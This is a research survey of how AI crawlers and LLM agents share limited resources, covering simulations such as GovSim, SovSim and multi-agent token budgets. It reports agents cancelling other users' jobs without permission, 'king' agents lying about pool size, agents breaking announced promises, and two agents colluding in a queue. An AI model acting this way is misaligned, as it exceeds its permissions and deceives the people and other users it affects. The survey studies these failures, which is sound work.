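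A limit on requests from each internet address stops working once a crawler spreads its requests over thousands of addresses. Some sites instead make every visitor's computer solve a small puzzle before it can open a page. If the puzzle takes one second, someone reading ten pages waits ten seconds. A crawler that fetches ten million pages needs about 2,800 hours of computing, which costs roughly a hundred dollars to rent. That would deter a hobbyist but not a large AI company, so the puzzle, like a flat fine at sea, deters the strongest users least. It may still stop a badly written crawler from fetching the same pages over and over.

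Agents that act for a user are harder to classify. User-triggered crawling grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026). An agent that opens a shop's page for a customer does what the customer could do by hand, but it doesn't look at the advertisements that pay for many sites. One large network now blocks agents by default from pages with advertisements on sites that newly join it. The law is also unsettled. In August 2026 a US federal appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent. The dispute was over the developer's decision not to have the agent announce itself.

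Charging crawlers would let them keep visiting and shift the cost to whoever causes it, as the fee did in the Grenoble experiment. *terms.txt* proposes a way for sites to state their conditions and charge for access, since robots.txt has no way to set a price or verify a crawler's identity. But charging has the same weakness as a ban, because a crawler that can pass for a human reader has no reason to pay. Large companies with a reputation to protect might pay anyway, particularly if courts began to treat disguised crawling as an offence.

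### What runs out

Server capacity recovers within minutes once the crawlers leave, so crawlers congest it rather than deplete it. Owners can also add capacity if they have the money, which for Wikipedia comes from donors. Maintainers' time is harder to replace. A volunteer who spends an afternoon blocking bots can't spend it on the software, and a volunteer who gives up may not come back.

The willingness to publish openly probably recovers most slowly, because an owner who has closed a site has little reason to reopen it while crawlers are still arriving. The spread of restrictions since 2023 is measured evidence that other users of this resource have changed their behaviour. The restrictions also affect people who did none of the crawling. Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Shayne Longpre and his co-authors that tight rules may degrade the openly available training collections, which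 researchers without their own crawler depend on.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites restrict AI crawlers far more often than sites that spread misinformation do. If crawlers obey these restrictions, unreliable text makes up a larger share of the pages open to them, even if nobody writes more of it.

Evidence that people contribute less is much weaker. Google's AI-written summaries, which appear above its search results, cut Wikipedia's visits from search by about 5%, according to a University of Washington paper described in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026). Google disputes the measure. Readers who never reach Wikipedia cannot become editors or donors, so a lasting fall in visits could eventually reduce both. That is a prediction, and a 5% fall in search visits is too small to show that it is happening.

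## How do AI agents of similar power share a limited resource?

Web crawlers from rival companies use the same server without knowing one another's plans. Researchers have put AI agents in a similar position in simulations, where the researchers can record what every agent takes and rerun the same scenario with another model. Most of these agents have equal powers, and many groups consist of copies of one model, so a capability gap cannot explain the failures in those groups.

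### GovSim's lake

The best-known of these simulations is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Every month each agent privately chooses how much to catch. The catches then become public, and the agents discuss them in a group chat. Whatever is left in the lake doubles by the next month, up to 100 tonnes, so the five can take 50 tonnes a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. A run lasts 12 months, but fishing ends early if the stock drops below 5 tonnes. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a river that factories pollute, use the same arithmetic.

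In an early version of the work, the researchers tested 15 language models in all three scenarios, and the resource collapsed in 43 of the 45 cases. Most of the smaller models emptied it in the first month. In the final version, the best model's survival rate, the share of runs in which the resource lasted to the last month, was 53%. Agents can preserve the resource and still catch less than they sustainably could. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the two successes in the early version, both kept fish in the lake all year, but each GPT-4 agent caught 109 tonnes and each GPT-4o agent caught 71, compared with the 120 each would have caught at the sustainable rate.

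Piatti and colleagues think most groups failed because the agents could not work out the long-term effect of everybody's catch. When they asked models one at a time how much to take, no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time, and the models that did so more often made the resource last longer. They also added a warning to each agent's memory that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, which made it last four months longer on average. However, the warning included the sustainable amount, so the agents no longer had to calculate it, as well as being reminded of the others. Talking also helped, and groups without a chat overused the resource by 22%.

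Those models are now more than two years old. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* repeated the experiment and largely confirmed that larger models do better. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without chat. Agents that tried to predict one another's catches took 207 units in total, compared with 600 for a year at the sustainable rate in the original game. The total rose to 400 when each agent instead used its assigned role and the state of the resource to work out how the group should divide the catch and what its own share was.

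### A shared energy reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a resource that, like the fish in the first section's lake, regrows fastest when it is half full. Four copies of one model each manage the electricity of a user who also produces some. Each user has 7.25 kilowatt-hours to spare by day and needs 10 at night, so the four together are 11 short each round. The models can cover the shortfall from a shared reserve, which holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours and starts at 30. They can also switch off part of their user's demand, charge a private battery, or add to the reserve.

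The agents cannot communicate or see what the others took. Each is instructed to keep its own user supplied for as long as the run lasts and is warned that heavy use of the reserve can reduce what the whole group has later. None is told to protect the reserve.

The researchers varied how fast the reserve regrows and left everything else the same. The table shows how far the reserve was below half full, its most productive level, averaged over 24 rounds and ten runs. A value of 0 means it never fell below that level, and 1 would mean it was always empty.

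| Model | Demand at 0.8 of the fastest regrowth | Demand equal to it | Demand at 1.1 times | Demand at 1.2 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

All three models kept the reserve healthy as long as regrowth could cover demand, and all three depleted it once demand exceeded regrowth by even 10%. When demand was 1.2 times regrowth, the reserve nearly ran out in 29 of 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20. The users then had to buy power from the grid, and at least 93% of those purchases fell in the second half of the run.

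Very little restraint would have prevented this. At 1.2 times, the reserve regrows by at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours a round, so the four agents had to save about 1.8 kilowatt-hours between them, or less than half a kilowatt-hour each out of the 10 they used at night. If they had drawn their whole shortfall every round, the reserve would have been empty by about round 10. It lasted longer, so the agents probably saved something, though power in their private batteries may account for part of the delay.

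To check that the reserve could have survived, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed the best plan for a single planner acting for all four users. This plan kept the reserve at least half full in every condition. They also computed what four separate users would do if each cared only about their own supply. These users also preserved the reserve if they valued supply in the next round at 95% of supply now. At 90% they drained it, with shortfalls of 0.36 and 0.58 in the two scarce conditions. Grok's results were almost identical. The other two models had smaller shortfalls, which match those of users who value the next round at between 90% and 92%. The researchers therefore say that the groups behave like impatient optimisers.

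Competent and reasonably patient selfish users would have kept the reserve, so the agents failed even by the standard of self-interest. This differs somewhat from Hardin's tragedy, in which each herdsman gains by adding animals. The reserve followed the same path as it did with the impatient users, but that match doesn't establish the agents' motive. An agent that misjudged the regrowth, or that expected the other three to drain the reserve anyway, could have produced the same path. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell these explanations apart.

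The calculation also depends on assumptions that the agents never saw. It treats a kilowatt-hour bought from the grid as twice as bad as one switched off, and a different ratio could change the point at which selfish users start to drain the reserve. It also has no final round, while the agents played 24 rounds without knowing when the run would end.

### When the group gets bigger

Four or five agents can in principle keep track of one another. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied groups of up to 256. To keep this affordable, they asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a short program, which played all the rounds. Half of the requests were for a strategy that put the group first, and half were for a selfish one.

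In the commons game, each player takes either half of its equal share of the stock or all of it. If everyone takes half, the stock grows back completely, but if everyone takes their full share in one round, it never grows back. A player who takes its full share doubles its own harvest for that round, whatever the size of the group, but the damage to the stock depends heavily on group size. In a group of four where the others take half, one such player lowers the next round's stock by 16%. In a group of 64, the stock falls by less than 1%, so a selfish player has almost no reason to notice the loss.

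When no selfish players were present, group-minded strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini did well at every group size, but those from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached only about half of the best possible result in groups of 64.

The researchers then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude chosen by someone earning more. In groups of four, 56% of users ended up with group-minded agents, and the groups earned 91% of the achievable range. In groups of 64, only 19% of users did, and the groups earned 15% of the range. In Hannesson's fishery, too, threats alone were less able to sustain an agreement as the number of users grew. The simulated users see only each other's earnings, and their agents choose between two actions without talking, so the simulation gives little indication of how fast any real service would decline.

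### Seven agents and a charging point

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) asked whether more sophisticated agents overload a resource more or less often. Seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that can serve only a limited number of them at once, such as a set of charging points. They don't know its capacity or how many agents there are.

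Each agent runs a tiny language model, with between 124 million and 410 million parameters, that forecasts the next number of users from recent ones. The simulation uses this forecast to estimate how likely there is to be room, which sets the chance that the agent tries to get in. In the more sophisticated versions, the agents run different models, learn from their results whether to follow their forecasts or do the opposite, and may form factions.

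The sophisticated populations overloaded the resource more often than the simplest one when it had places for fewer than about half of the agents. Above that point they hardly ever overloaded it, and the simplest population did worse. The reversal came near one half in groups of 7, 11 and 15. Johnson attributes it to factions. In groups of seven, the agents usually split into two opposing blocs of three and one loner, and a bloc of three fits into four places but not into two.

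The comparison is not entirely fair, because the simplest population may do well due to a good rate its designer chose in advance, rather than its simplicity. Each of its agents tries to use the resource with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, so on average as many agents try as there are places. With one place for seven agents, this rule overloads the resource in about 26% of rounds, while the most sophisticated population overloaded it in 91.5%. The sophisticated agents' chance of trying depends instead on forecasts and learned habits, which do not guarantee that the right number will try.

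Johnson also reports that some individuals do very well while the system fails. When the charging point had one place, agents in the best-placed faction won 84% of rounds. However, the scoring rule counts staying away as a win whenever the charging point overloads, which happened in 91.5% of rounds. These agents must therefore have earned at least 76 of their 84 percentage points by staying away rather than by charging.

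The game's capacity is the same in every round, however much the agents crowded it in the previous one. The game therefore models congestion, such as crawlers crowding a web server, not a stock that regrows.

### One agent for everybody, or one each

A group of users could avoid much of this by sharing a single agent. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) measured the benefit in *Worse Together*. In their main test, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Each researcher has a queue of jobs, and the budget cannot cover them all. In one scenario, the jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million. The researchers describe their deadlines and the consequences of missing them, but nobody ranks one researcher's jobs against another's.

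Either one agent, the coordinator, handles all the requests, or each user has a separate agent that can message the others. The researchers also compared the two arrangements in other settings. In one, software developers queue for a few testing machines before a release, and in another, patients' agents try to get urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table gives the results as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

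| Setting | Claude Opus 5, coordinator | Claude Opus 5, one agent each | Claude Sonnet 5, coordinator | Claude Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

Separate agents that could not send messages did much worse on the token budget, reaching 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

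Much of the loss seems to come from unfinished work. Skippers who split a limited catch equally all get some fish, but two agents that split a budget of 10 million tokens between two jobs that each need 10 million may finish neither. One agent has to drop its job, and the agents seldom settled which one. The share of agents that ever acted also fell with team size, from 82% in teams of 4 to 25% in teams of 16 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5.

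Other agents settled the matter by force. Those built on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, Sonnet 5 agents did so about once in two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so the group got more value out of the budget at the expense of whoever lost a job. (Another AI model decided whether the owner had agreed, and the researchers did not check its judgments against people's.)

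Paliskara and colleagues found a different remedy for each setting. For the token budget, they added a team leader with no jobs of its own. Teams with a leader beat teams without one at every size, and in teams of four and eight, a leader told to rank jobs by value also beat the coordinator. In the software setting, telling everyone the release manager's priorities and dropping the last item brought both models to 97%. In the clinic, firmer instructions to book patients the same day raised Opus 5 to 95.3% and Sonnet 5 to 91.8%.

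In a fourth setting, agents placing a group order often checked out before they had read their messages. The researchers reran the failed Opus 5 attempts and blocked the checkout until the agent had read everything. The agent honoured the request it had previously ignored in 73% of these reruns, but it also did so in 46% of reruns without the block, so about six in ten of the successes were due to chance.

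All of these remedies require someone who can appoint a leader or change the software, and agents that meet on a public server have no one who can do either.

Equally capable agents can also end up with very unequal shares. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had several equally capable agents compete for a small supply of cheap computing time, with the option of paying a fee to guarantee a place in the queue. Some agents repeatedly captured the cheap slots, while the rest had to accept slower service or could not afford any. In some runs, two agents moved each other forward and delayed everyone else, though they had not been told to cooperate. The rules of the queue let some agents take more than others.

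### Capacity that nobody uses

Agents can also fail by underusing a shared resource. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. The larger server broke down and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as unavailable. In controlled tests, no agent on the two main models tried the larger server unless its instructions explained that a failed server could recover.

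The researchers then showed the agents a record of a successful request to the larger server. Nine jobs and one round remained, and the larger server had room for six jobs and the smaller for two. Sending seven agents to the larger server and two to the smaller would have completed eight jobs. With four of the five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, all or nearly all of the agents chose the larger server, which completed six jobs while the smaller one sat idle. Agents on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favored the smaller server and completed 4.9 jobs on average. If each agent had independently picked the larger server with a probability of 74%, the group would have averaged 7.4 jobs.

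The agents all had the same prompt, so they made the same choice. Telling Claude Haiku 5.5 agents that nine of them were competing changed nothing. Ezaki and colleagues then added an unexplained random number to each prompt. When every agent had a different number, Sol groups completed 7.25 jobs instead of 6, and Gemini groups completed 7.25 instead of 5.04. When the whole group had the same number, Sol groups did worse than with no number. The Sol agents appear to have used the number to choose a server. In an earlier test, agents with a number below 0.7 never chose the smaller server, while two thirds of those with a higher number did. Haiku agents ignored their numbers, and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna agents hardly responded to theirs.

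Yuan and colleagues call this problem the symmetry trap. In one of their tests, two agents had to pick up different balls from a table. They reached for the same ball, saw that they had collided, and both switched to the same other ball. Labeling one agent the leader and the other the follower did not help. Having each agent predict the other's choice helped somewhat, but the predictions were right only about 30% of the time when the agents needed to choose differently. They were right more than 90% of the time when the agents needed to choose alike, but the agents would have managed that without predictions.

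Agents that fish the same lake should benefit from being alike. If five copies of a model each decide to catch 10 tonnes, they solve GovSim without communicating. An agent that knew the others were copies could treat its own catch as a decision for all five, which is how the cooperative fishers in Dayanıklı and Laurière's model choose their effort. But copies interfere with each other when each has to take something different, such as a different server, job or turn.

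### Holding back to the point of ruin

In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) found that some agents took too little from a shared stock to stay solvent. They ran 540 agents in groups of four, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro, and told them that they were drawing on a shared stock over eight periods. A third of the agents also had to stay solvent. These agents started with 50 units, added whatever they took, and paid 20 each period, so they needed to take an average of 13.75 per period to last until the end. Of these, the Claude agents took 13.4 on average, and 22% of them went bankrupt, compared with 25% of the Llama agents and 32% of the Nova agents.

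Afterwards the researchers asked every agent how much it would take at each level of use by the others. None of the 540 chose to take the maximum regardless, whereas roughly 30% of people are free riders in a similar test based on a different game. The agents' restraint protected nothing, however, because the researchers had programmed the stock to fill every request in full, and no agent's use could affect another's. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the agents would cooperate in a real dilemma, but it suggests that they acted on the story about a shared stock more than on their own accounts. Claude agents without the solvency rule also showed less restraint in the last period, raising their take by about 18 units when there was no future left to save for.

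### Does greater ability bring more restraint?

On the evidence so far, greater ability does not reliably help AI agents sustain a shared resource. GovSim provides the strongest evidence that it helps, since the larger models of 2024 kept the fish stock in a simulated lake from collapsing for longer and were better at working out a sustainable catch. But larger models differ from smaller ones in training as well as arithmetic, so a comparison of 15 models cannot isolate the effect of ability.

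The energy study has a cleaner test, because the researchers had the same models do more reasoning. At the highest demand, this cut Gemini's shortfall from 0.46 to 0.10. GPT and Grok showed no significant change, and all three groups still let the reserve fall below its most productive level.

On the shared token budget, Claude Opus 5 scored about twice as high as Claude Sonnet 5, both when one agent served all users and when each user had a separate agent. But separate agents reached only 47% of the single agent's score with Opus 5 and 38% with Sonnet 5, so even the stronger model lost about half of the value to poor coordination. On the two servers, Opus 5.5 and Sol had time to reason but left as much capacity idle as the quicker models did. Johnson cites a test in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse at the charging game than the tiny models. It is hard to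 know how much weight to give this result, because a model can fail at such a game simply by being too similar to its rivals.

Downes and colleagues propose that better reasoning moves agents towards what the stated payoffs reward. They cite work in which reasoning models followed incentives more closely than chat models did, and other work in which reasoning models became free riders in games where contributing did not benefit the contributor. This would also explain the results in GovSim, where an agent that plans for 12 months gains by leaving fish in the lake. If so, a more capable agent would conserve a resource while its user has a stake in the future, and stop when that stake ends. The energy study fits this less well, because its agents had good reason to save power for later rounds and harder thinking helped only one model in three.

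## What happens when AI agents differ in power or restraint?

Researchers have started to give one agent in a group more power or fewer scruples than the rest, and to mix different models in one group.

### A king among copies of itself

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, built SovSim, a simulation for AI agents based on the game in which Cox and colleagues' human kings emptied a shared pool. SovSim keeps the human game's $120 pool, its $30 limit for ordinary players and its payoffs, but it lasts twelve rounds instead of one, and the pool regrows. Whatever the four agents leave doubles by the next round, up to $120, but if they leave less than $12, the pool is gone for good. The group can therefore take $60 a round, or $15 each, without shrinking the pool.

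The game has four versions. In the first, all four agents choose at once. In the second, a boss chooses last and has the usual limit. In the third, a king chooses last and has no limit. In the fourth, the king also announces the size of the pool at the start of each round and may lie about it. Borah ran each version five times with each of eleven models, using copies of the same model for all four agents. The table shows how many of the five runs lasted to the final round.

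| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

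Averaged over the models, the survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. The 55 runs in each version are not independent, because Borah set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so the five runs of one model often went exactly the same way. The fact that nine of the eleven models did worse under a king than among equals is better evidence than the averages.

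Borah replaced the words "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels in tests of two models and found no real difference, so the agents were probably not just role-playing kings and peasants.

### What the boss and the king gained

With six of the eleven models, adding a boss did not harm the pool but did change how the money was divided. GPT-5's three workers took about $9 each in most rounds, which left room for their boss to take $30. The total was $57, so the pool refilled every time. The reported payoffs imply that the boss earned about $293 over the game and each worker about $216, compared with about $231 each for four equal GPT-5 agents.

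Most kings, by contrast, took so much that they reduced their own earnings. Suppose the three peasants take $15 each, which leaves $75. If the king also takes $15, it earns $20 that round ($5 from what it took and $15 as its quarter of the remaining $60), and the pool refills. A selfish king that planned ahead would do this for eleven rounds and take everything in the twelfth, earning $245 in total. A king that takes everything in the first round earns $25, and the game ends. GPT-4o mini's kings took $72.60 on average in the first round, and the pool never survived that round.

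The models could do this reasoning when Borah asked for it directly. In a separate test, six of them had to choose between taking the maximum and following a sustainable plan that yielded more over several rounds, and all six got at least 92% of the questions right. GPT-4o mini also picked a sustainable amount every time when asked how much to take. o4-mini spotted every false announcement by a king, but still lost the pool after 1.2 rounds on average in the game with the lying king. Skill at these questions is therefore weak evidence of survival under a king. Among equals, the model that scored lowest on choosing a sustainable amount was also the only one that ever lost the pool, but with six models that could easily be chance.

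Borah finds a much stronger link between the share of the remaining pool that the king takes and how long the pool lasts (a correlation of −0.93 across the six models). This is nearly true by definition, because a king who takes most of what is left empties the pool, but it does confirm that the group's outcome depends mainly on the king.

The peasants' behaviour is more informative about restraint. Under a boss, GPT-5's workers first took more than an equal sustainable share in the last round. Under a king, its peasants did so in the second round on average. People who read samples of the agents' stated reasoning classed 90% of the workers' samples as cooperative and 65% of the peasants' as self-interested. Some peasants argued that holding back was futile when the king could take everything. But comparing the rounds exaggerates the change, because Borah defines an equal sustainable share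 as an eighth of the current pool. Once a king has shrunk the pool, a peasant who goes on taking $15 counts as taking too much.

### Kings who held back

GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash kept the pool going under a king in all five runs. GPT-4o's king took roughly $15 to $20 a round until the twelfth and last, when it took about $75, explaining that there was "no need to consider sustainability or regeneration". Agents with equal power also stopped holding back when they knew which round was the last. In several of the groups that count as successes, the payoffs show that all four agents took the maximum in the last round and left nothing.

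With Gemini, the weaker agents (the peasants) took more than an equal sustainable share in every round, while the king took less than that in all rounds but one. An agent that moves last can see exactly how much the others have left, so it is best placed to protect the resource by taking only what the pool can spare. But when the king could misreport how much was in the pool, the king no longer protected the resource, and the Gemini pools collapsed after three rounds.

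In the six models Borah examined closely, the kings announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, usually one that was too low, so that the peasants would take less. Across those models, lying mostly let the king take what the peasants held back. The king's average share of what the peasants left rose from 56% to 65%, with no detectable difference in how long the pool lasted.

Four of the six AI kings, including GPT-4o's, took much less than human kings, who took an average of $48.16. The people were playing a single round, though, so they had no need to save anything for later rounds. Borah writes that GPT-4o's kings were the closest to human ones, but this mistakenly compares the $17.40 they took in the first round with $18.16, which is only what the human kings took beyond the ordinary $30 limit.

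SovSim's strong agent has more rights than the others, not more skill. A king may empty the pool, but all four agents run the same model, so none is more capable than the rest. The agents also can't talk, make agreements or punish each other. Real users can usually do at least one of these and, unlike the agents, don't usually know which season is the last. These differences probably make the results look worse than those of a comparable group that could talk and set rules. On the other hand, the pool is very forgiving. It recovers fully from losing half its value in a round, which no fish stock does.

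### A greedy newcomer

An agent can also disrupt a group without having more power than the others. In GovSim, the simulated lake from the previous section, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a fifth that had not seen those months. The fifth agent could catch no more than the others, but it was instructed to maximise its own profit and not to care about them.

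The survival rate fell from 53.3% (eight of fifteen runs) to 33.3% (five of fifteen). The resource lasted an average of 6.6 months, down from 9.3, and the average agent took 35 units, down from 66. An equality score, on which 100 means that every agent took the same amount, fell from 94 to 72. A difference of three runs is weak evidence, but all four measures fell.

In one successful GovSim run, the newcomer took a great deal in its first month, then cut back after the four other agents talked to it. SovSim's peasants had no chance to talk an agent into cutting back. The newcomer's restraint is also what Ostrom and colleagues would hope for when established users enforce their rules, though the four GovSim agents could enforce theirs only through persuasion.

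### One careful model among four others

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse case in *OpenSocialJax*, where one agent holds back and the other four don't. The agents share a small grid world with six patches of apple trees. A picked tree grows a new apple only if other apples still hang nearby, and it regrows sooner when there are more of them, so a patch picked bare stays bare. An apple's points and its effect on regrowth depend on its colour and ripeness, and the agents have to discover these rules by eating. They play five trials of up to 400 steps in the same orchard and carry short notes from one trial to the next. They can't talk, but each can fire a beam that temporarily sends a rival away.

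The researchers first ran teams of five copies of the same model. None of the eight models' teams kept its orchard alive for a full trial. Claude Opus 5.5's orchards lasted much longer than the rest, and its agents averaged 13.5 points each, while the other models averaged between 8.3 and 10.2. Claude's agents did better partly because they chose apples more skillfully, eating 72% of them at the best-paying stage, against 35% to 52% for the others, and partly because they waited for the trees to regrow.

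Claude agents became less restrained over repeated trials, even when they shared the orchard only with copies of themselves. The orchard lasted longest in the second trial and was depleted sooner in each later one. From the third trial on, the agents concluded in nearly all of their notes that holding back wasn't worthwhile because the others stripped the patches anyway.

Guo and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 5.5 one seat and filled the other four with a GPT, a GLM, a DeepSeek and a Qwen model. This group stripped the orchard as fast as the weaker models' own teams did. Claude's score fell to the level of the others, some of which did slightly better than they had in teams of their own model. Claude kept its skill at picking apples at the best stage but stopped leaving any to regrow. It wrote in one note that "Apples held back mostly go to others" and in another that firing at the worst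 offender once or twice had not stopped that agent.

The team's second game had the opposite result. Apples grow only while a shared river is clean, and cleaning it takes time that an agent could spend collecting apples. In the mixed group, Claude kept cleaning and did a growing share of the work, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. The river stayed clean enough for the group to collect more apples than any single-model team except Claude's own. But Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

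The two games reward a lone cooperator differently. The researchers measured this by instructing agents built on GPT-6 Luna to care either about the group or only about their own score. In the river game, one cooperator among four selfish agents earned more than selfish agents did among themselves, because without it there would have been hardly any apples. In the orchard, the selfish agents earned more however many of the others cooperated. A cooperator in the river game increases the supply of apples, while one in the orchard only leaves some unpicked. The mixed results come from three orchards and three rivers, so the scores are rough, but Claude's notes and behaviour support the same explanation.

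The most capable agent in the orchard gained nothing from being there. Its advantage came partly from restraint, which helps only if the other agents are restrained too.

### Models that read promises differently

Agents from different companies may also disagree about what a promise is. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played ten rounds of several games. In each round, every agent made a private plan, announced what it would do, heard the others' announcements and then acted. They did not have to do what they had announced. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

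The clearest case of exploitation came in a game about a shared restaurant bill. Each of five diners orders a cheap or an expensive dish, and they split the bill equally. Each diner always does better by ordering the expensive dish, but if everyone orders it, they all do worse than if nobody had. A single Llama agent averaged 0.02 a round among four Claude agents, which averaged 2.62. Among four GPT agents, Llama averaged 0.82 and the GPT agents 2.37. The Llama agent tended to order the cheap dish when the others said they would do the same, and the others then ordered the expensive one. The gap was present in both the first and tenth rounds, although the agents rated one another's trustworthiness after every round and saw those ratings in the next.

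In another game, a small commons, five fishers each catch between 0 and 5 fish. If the total goes above 15, the lake collapses and nobody gets any that round, so the best equal outcome is 3 each. The table gives average catches per round, with the agent that differs from the others announcing first.

| Group | The odd agent out | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Five Llama | – | 2.05 |
| Five GPT | – | 1.12 |
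| Five Claude | – | 1.15 |
| One Claude, four Llama | 3.58 | 2.08 |
| One GPT, four Llama | 2.77 | 2.01 |
| One Llama, four GPT | 1.39 | 1.50 |
| One Llama, four Claude | 1.43 | 2.10 |

Among groups made up of a single model, Llama groups did best because their agents caught about two fish each and almost never crashed the lake's fish stock. Groups of the other two models kept crashing it, and GPT agents in these groups did not do what they had announced about three quarters of the time. A lone Claude agent among Llama agents earned much more than they did, and more than Claude ever earned in an all-Claude group. The Llama agents caught as much as before. Four agents who fish this cautiously leave room for about seven more fish under the limit, so a fifth agent who takes up to five stays within it.

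This is the closest thing to a test of one stronger model in a commons of weaker ones, and on these numbers the newcomer took what the others left, as GPT-5's boss did. The others' restraint lasted all ten rounds. But the lake starts afresh every round, so a rival's overfishing, however large, could do no lasting harm. It is also doubtful that Claude's advantage came from ability, since Claude may have had a different idea of what announcements are for. A lone GPT agent among Llama agents caught 3.83 when it announced last, compared with 2.77 when it announced first, which does look like an advantage of information.

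### Agents that did worse than the people beside them

So far the more powerful or less scrupulous agent has usually gained at least a little, and the kings who grabbed early were the main exception. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), the users with AI agents came out behind. Twenty commuters choose between two identical roads every day for 40 days. The drive takes 20 minutes on an empty road, 60 minutes if the commuters split evenly, and 100 minutes if they all take the same road. Each morning they all get the same message, which names the road that was less crowded the day before and warns that many drivers will see this and switch to it, so it may become congested.

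All-human groups averaged 62 minutes. All-agent groups, running GPT-5.4 mini, averaged 96 minutes because nearly every agent took the warning seriously and stayed on the crowded road. As a result, what the warning predicted did not happen. The agents stayed even though they could see from their own records how slow that road had been.

The researchers then mixed the two in 24 groups with 240 paid participants, who knew that some of the other players were AI but not how many.

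| Agents in the group of 20 | Average drive, agents (minutes) | Average drive, people (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 66.5 | 57.2 |
| 15 | 80.2 | 43.5 |

With 15 agents in the group, the people learned to take the emptier road, choosing it about 62% of the time in the first few rounds and 95% in the last ten. If all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other, the agents drive for 80 minutes and the people for 40. Any one agent could cut its drive to 44 minutes if it were the only one to switch roads. Over the whole game, more than half of the people averaged less than 60 minutes, but none of the agents did.

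The average for the whole group improved to 71 minutes, from 96 in a group of agents only, so reporting only the average would have made the mixture look like a success for everyone. If the agents had been driving for customers, those customers would have been worse off.

How far this generalises depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also avoided the named road more when they got the warning, but they never all chose the other one. GPT-5.4 mini did better when it was allowed to reason first. GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning level, crowded onto one road even without the warning, so using a newer model that reasons before choosing doesn't reliably prevent crowding. The mixed groups used only GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning and always with the warning, the setting in which agents did worst. Roads also clear overnight, so this is congestion, like crawlers on a server,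 rather than depletion.

People gained here because their opponents were predictable. The agents were identical and each had the same message, so a person could profit from them without understanding them. Most people had little idea how many of the players were AI, and participants put the share at well over 60% whether it was 25% or 75%. A group of copies may be easy to exploit for anyone who differs from them, such as a person or a rival company's model.

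### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates the effect of a difference in harvesting ability. SovSim's kings have more rights, and the newcomer has worse intentions. In the orchard, skill and restraint vary together from model to model, and in Shi and colleagues' commons the stock never carries over. No published experiment seems to use a resource that regrows, keep the rules and the model the same, and increase one AI agent's harvesting ability in measured steps.

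In a simple experiment, five agents, all copies of one model, would fish the lake from the first section, which starts full at 100 tonnes, and agree to go out 40 days a year each. Four boats would have the ordinary catchability of 0.001, and the fifth would have 1.5, 2 or 4 times that, depending on the run. The experimenters would record the year in which one of the other four first goes out more than 40 days, and the year in which the stock falls below 50 tonnes. Counting days is safer than counting catches, because a strong boat can catch a lot while keeping the agreement, and a weak boat can catch little while breaking it if the stock is shrinking. The agents shouldn't know which year is the last.

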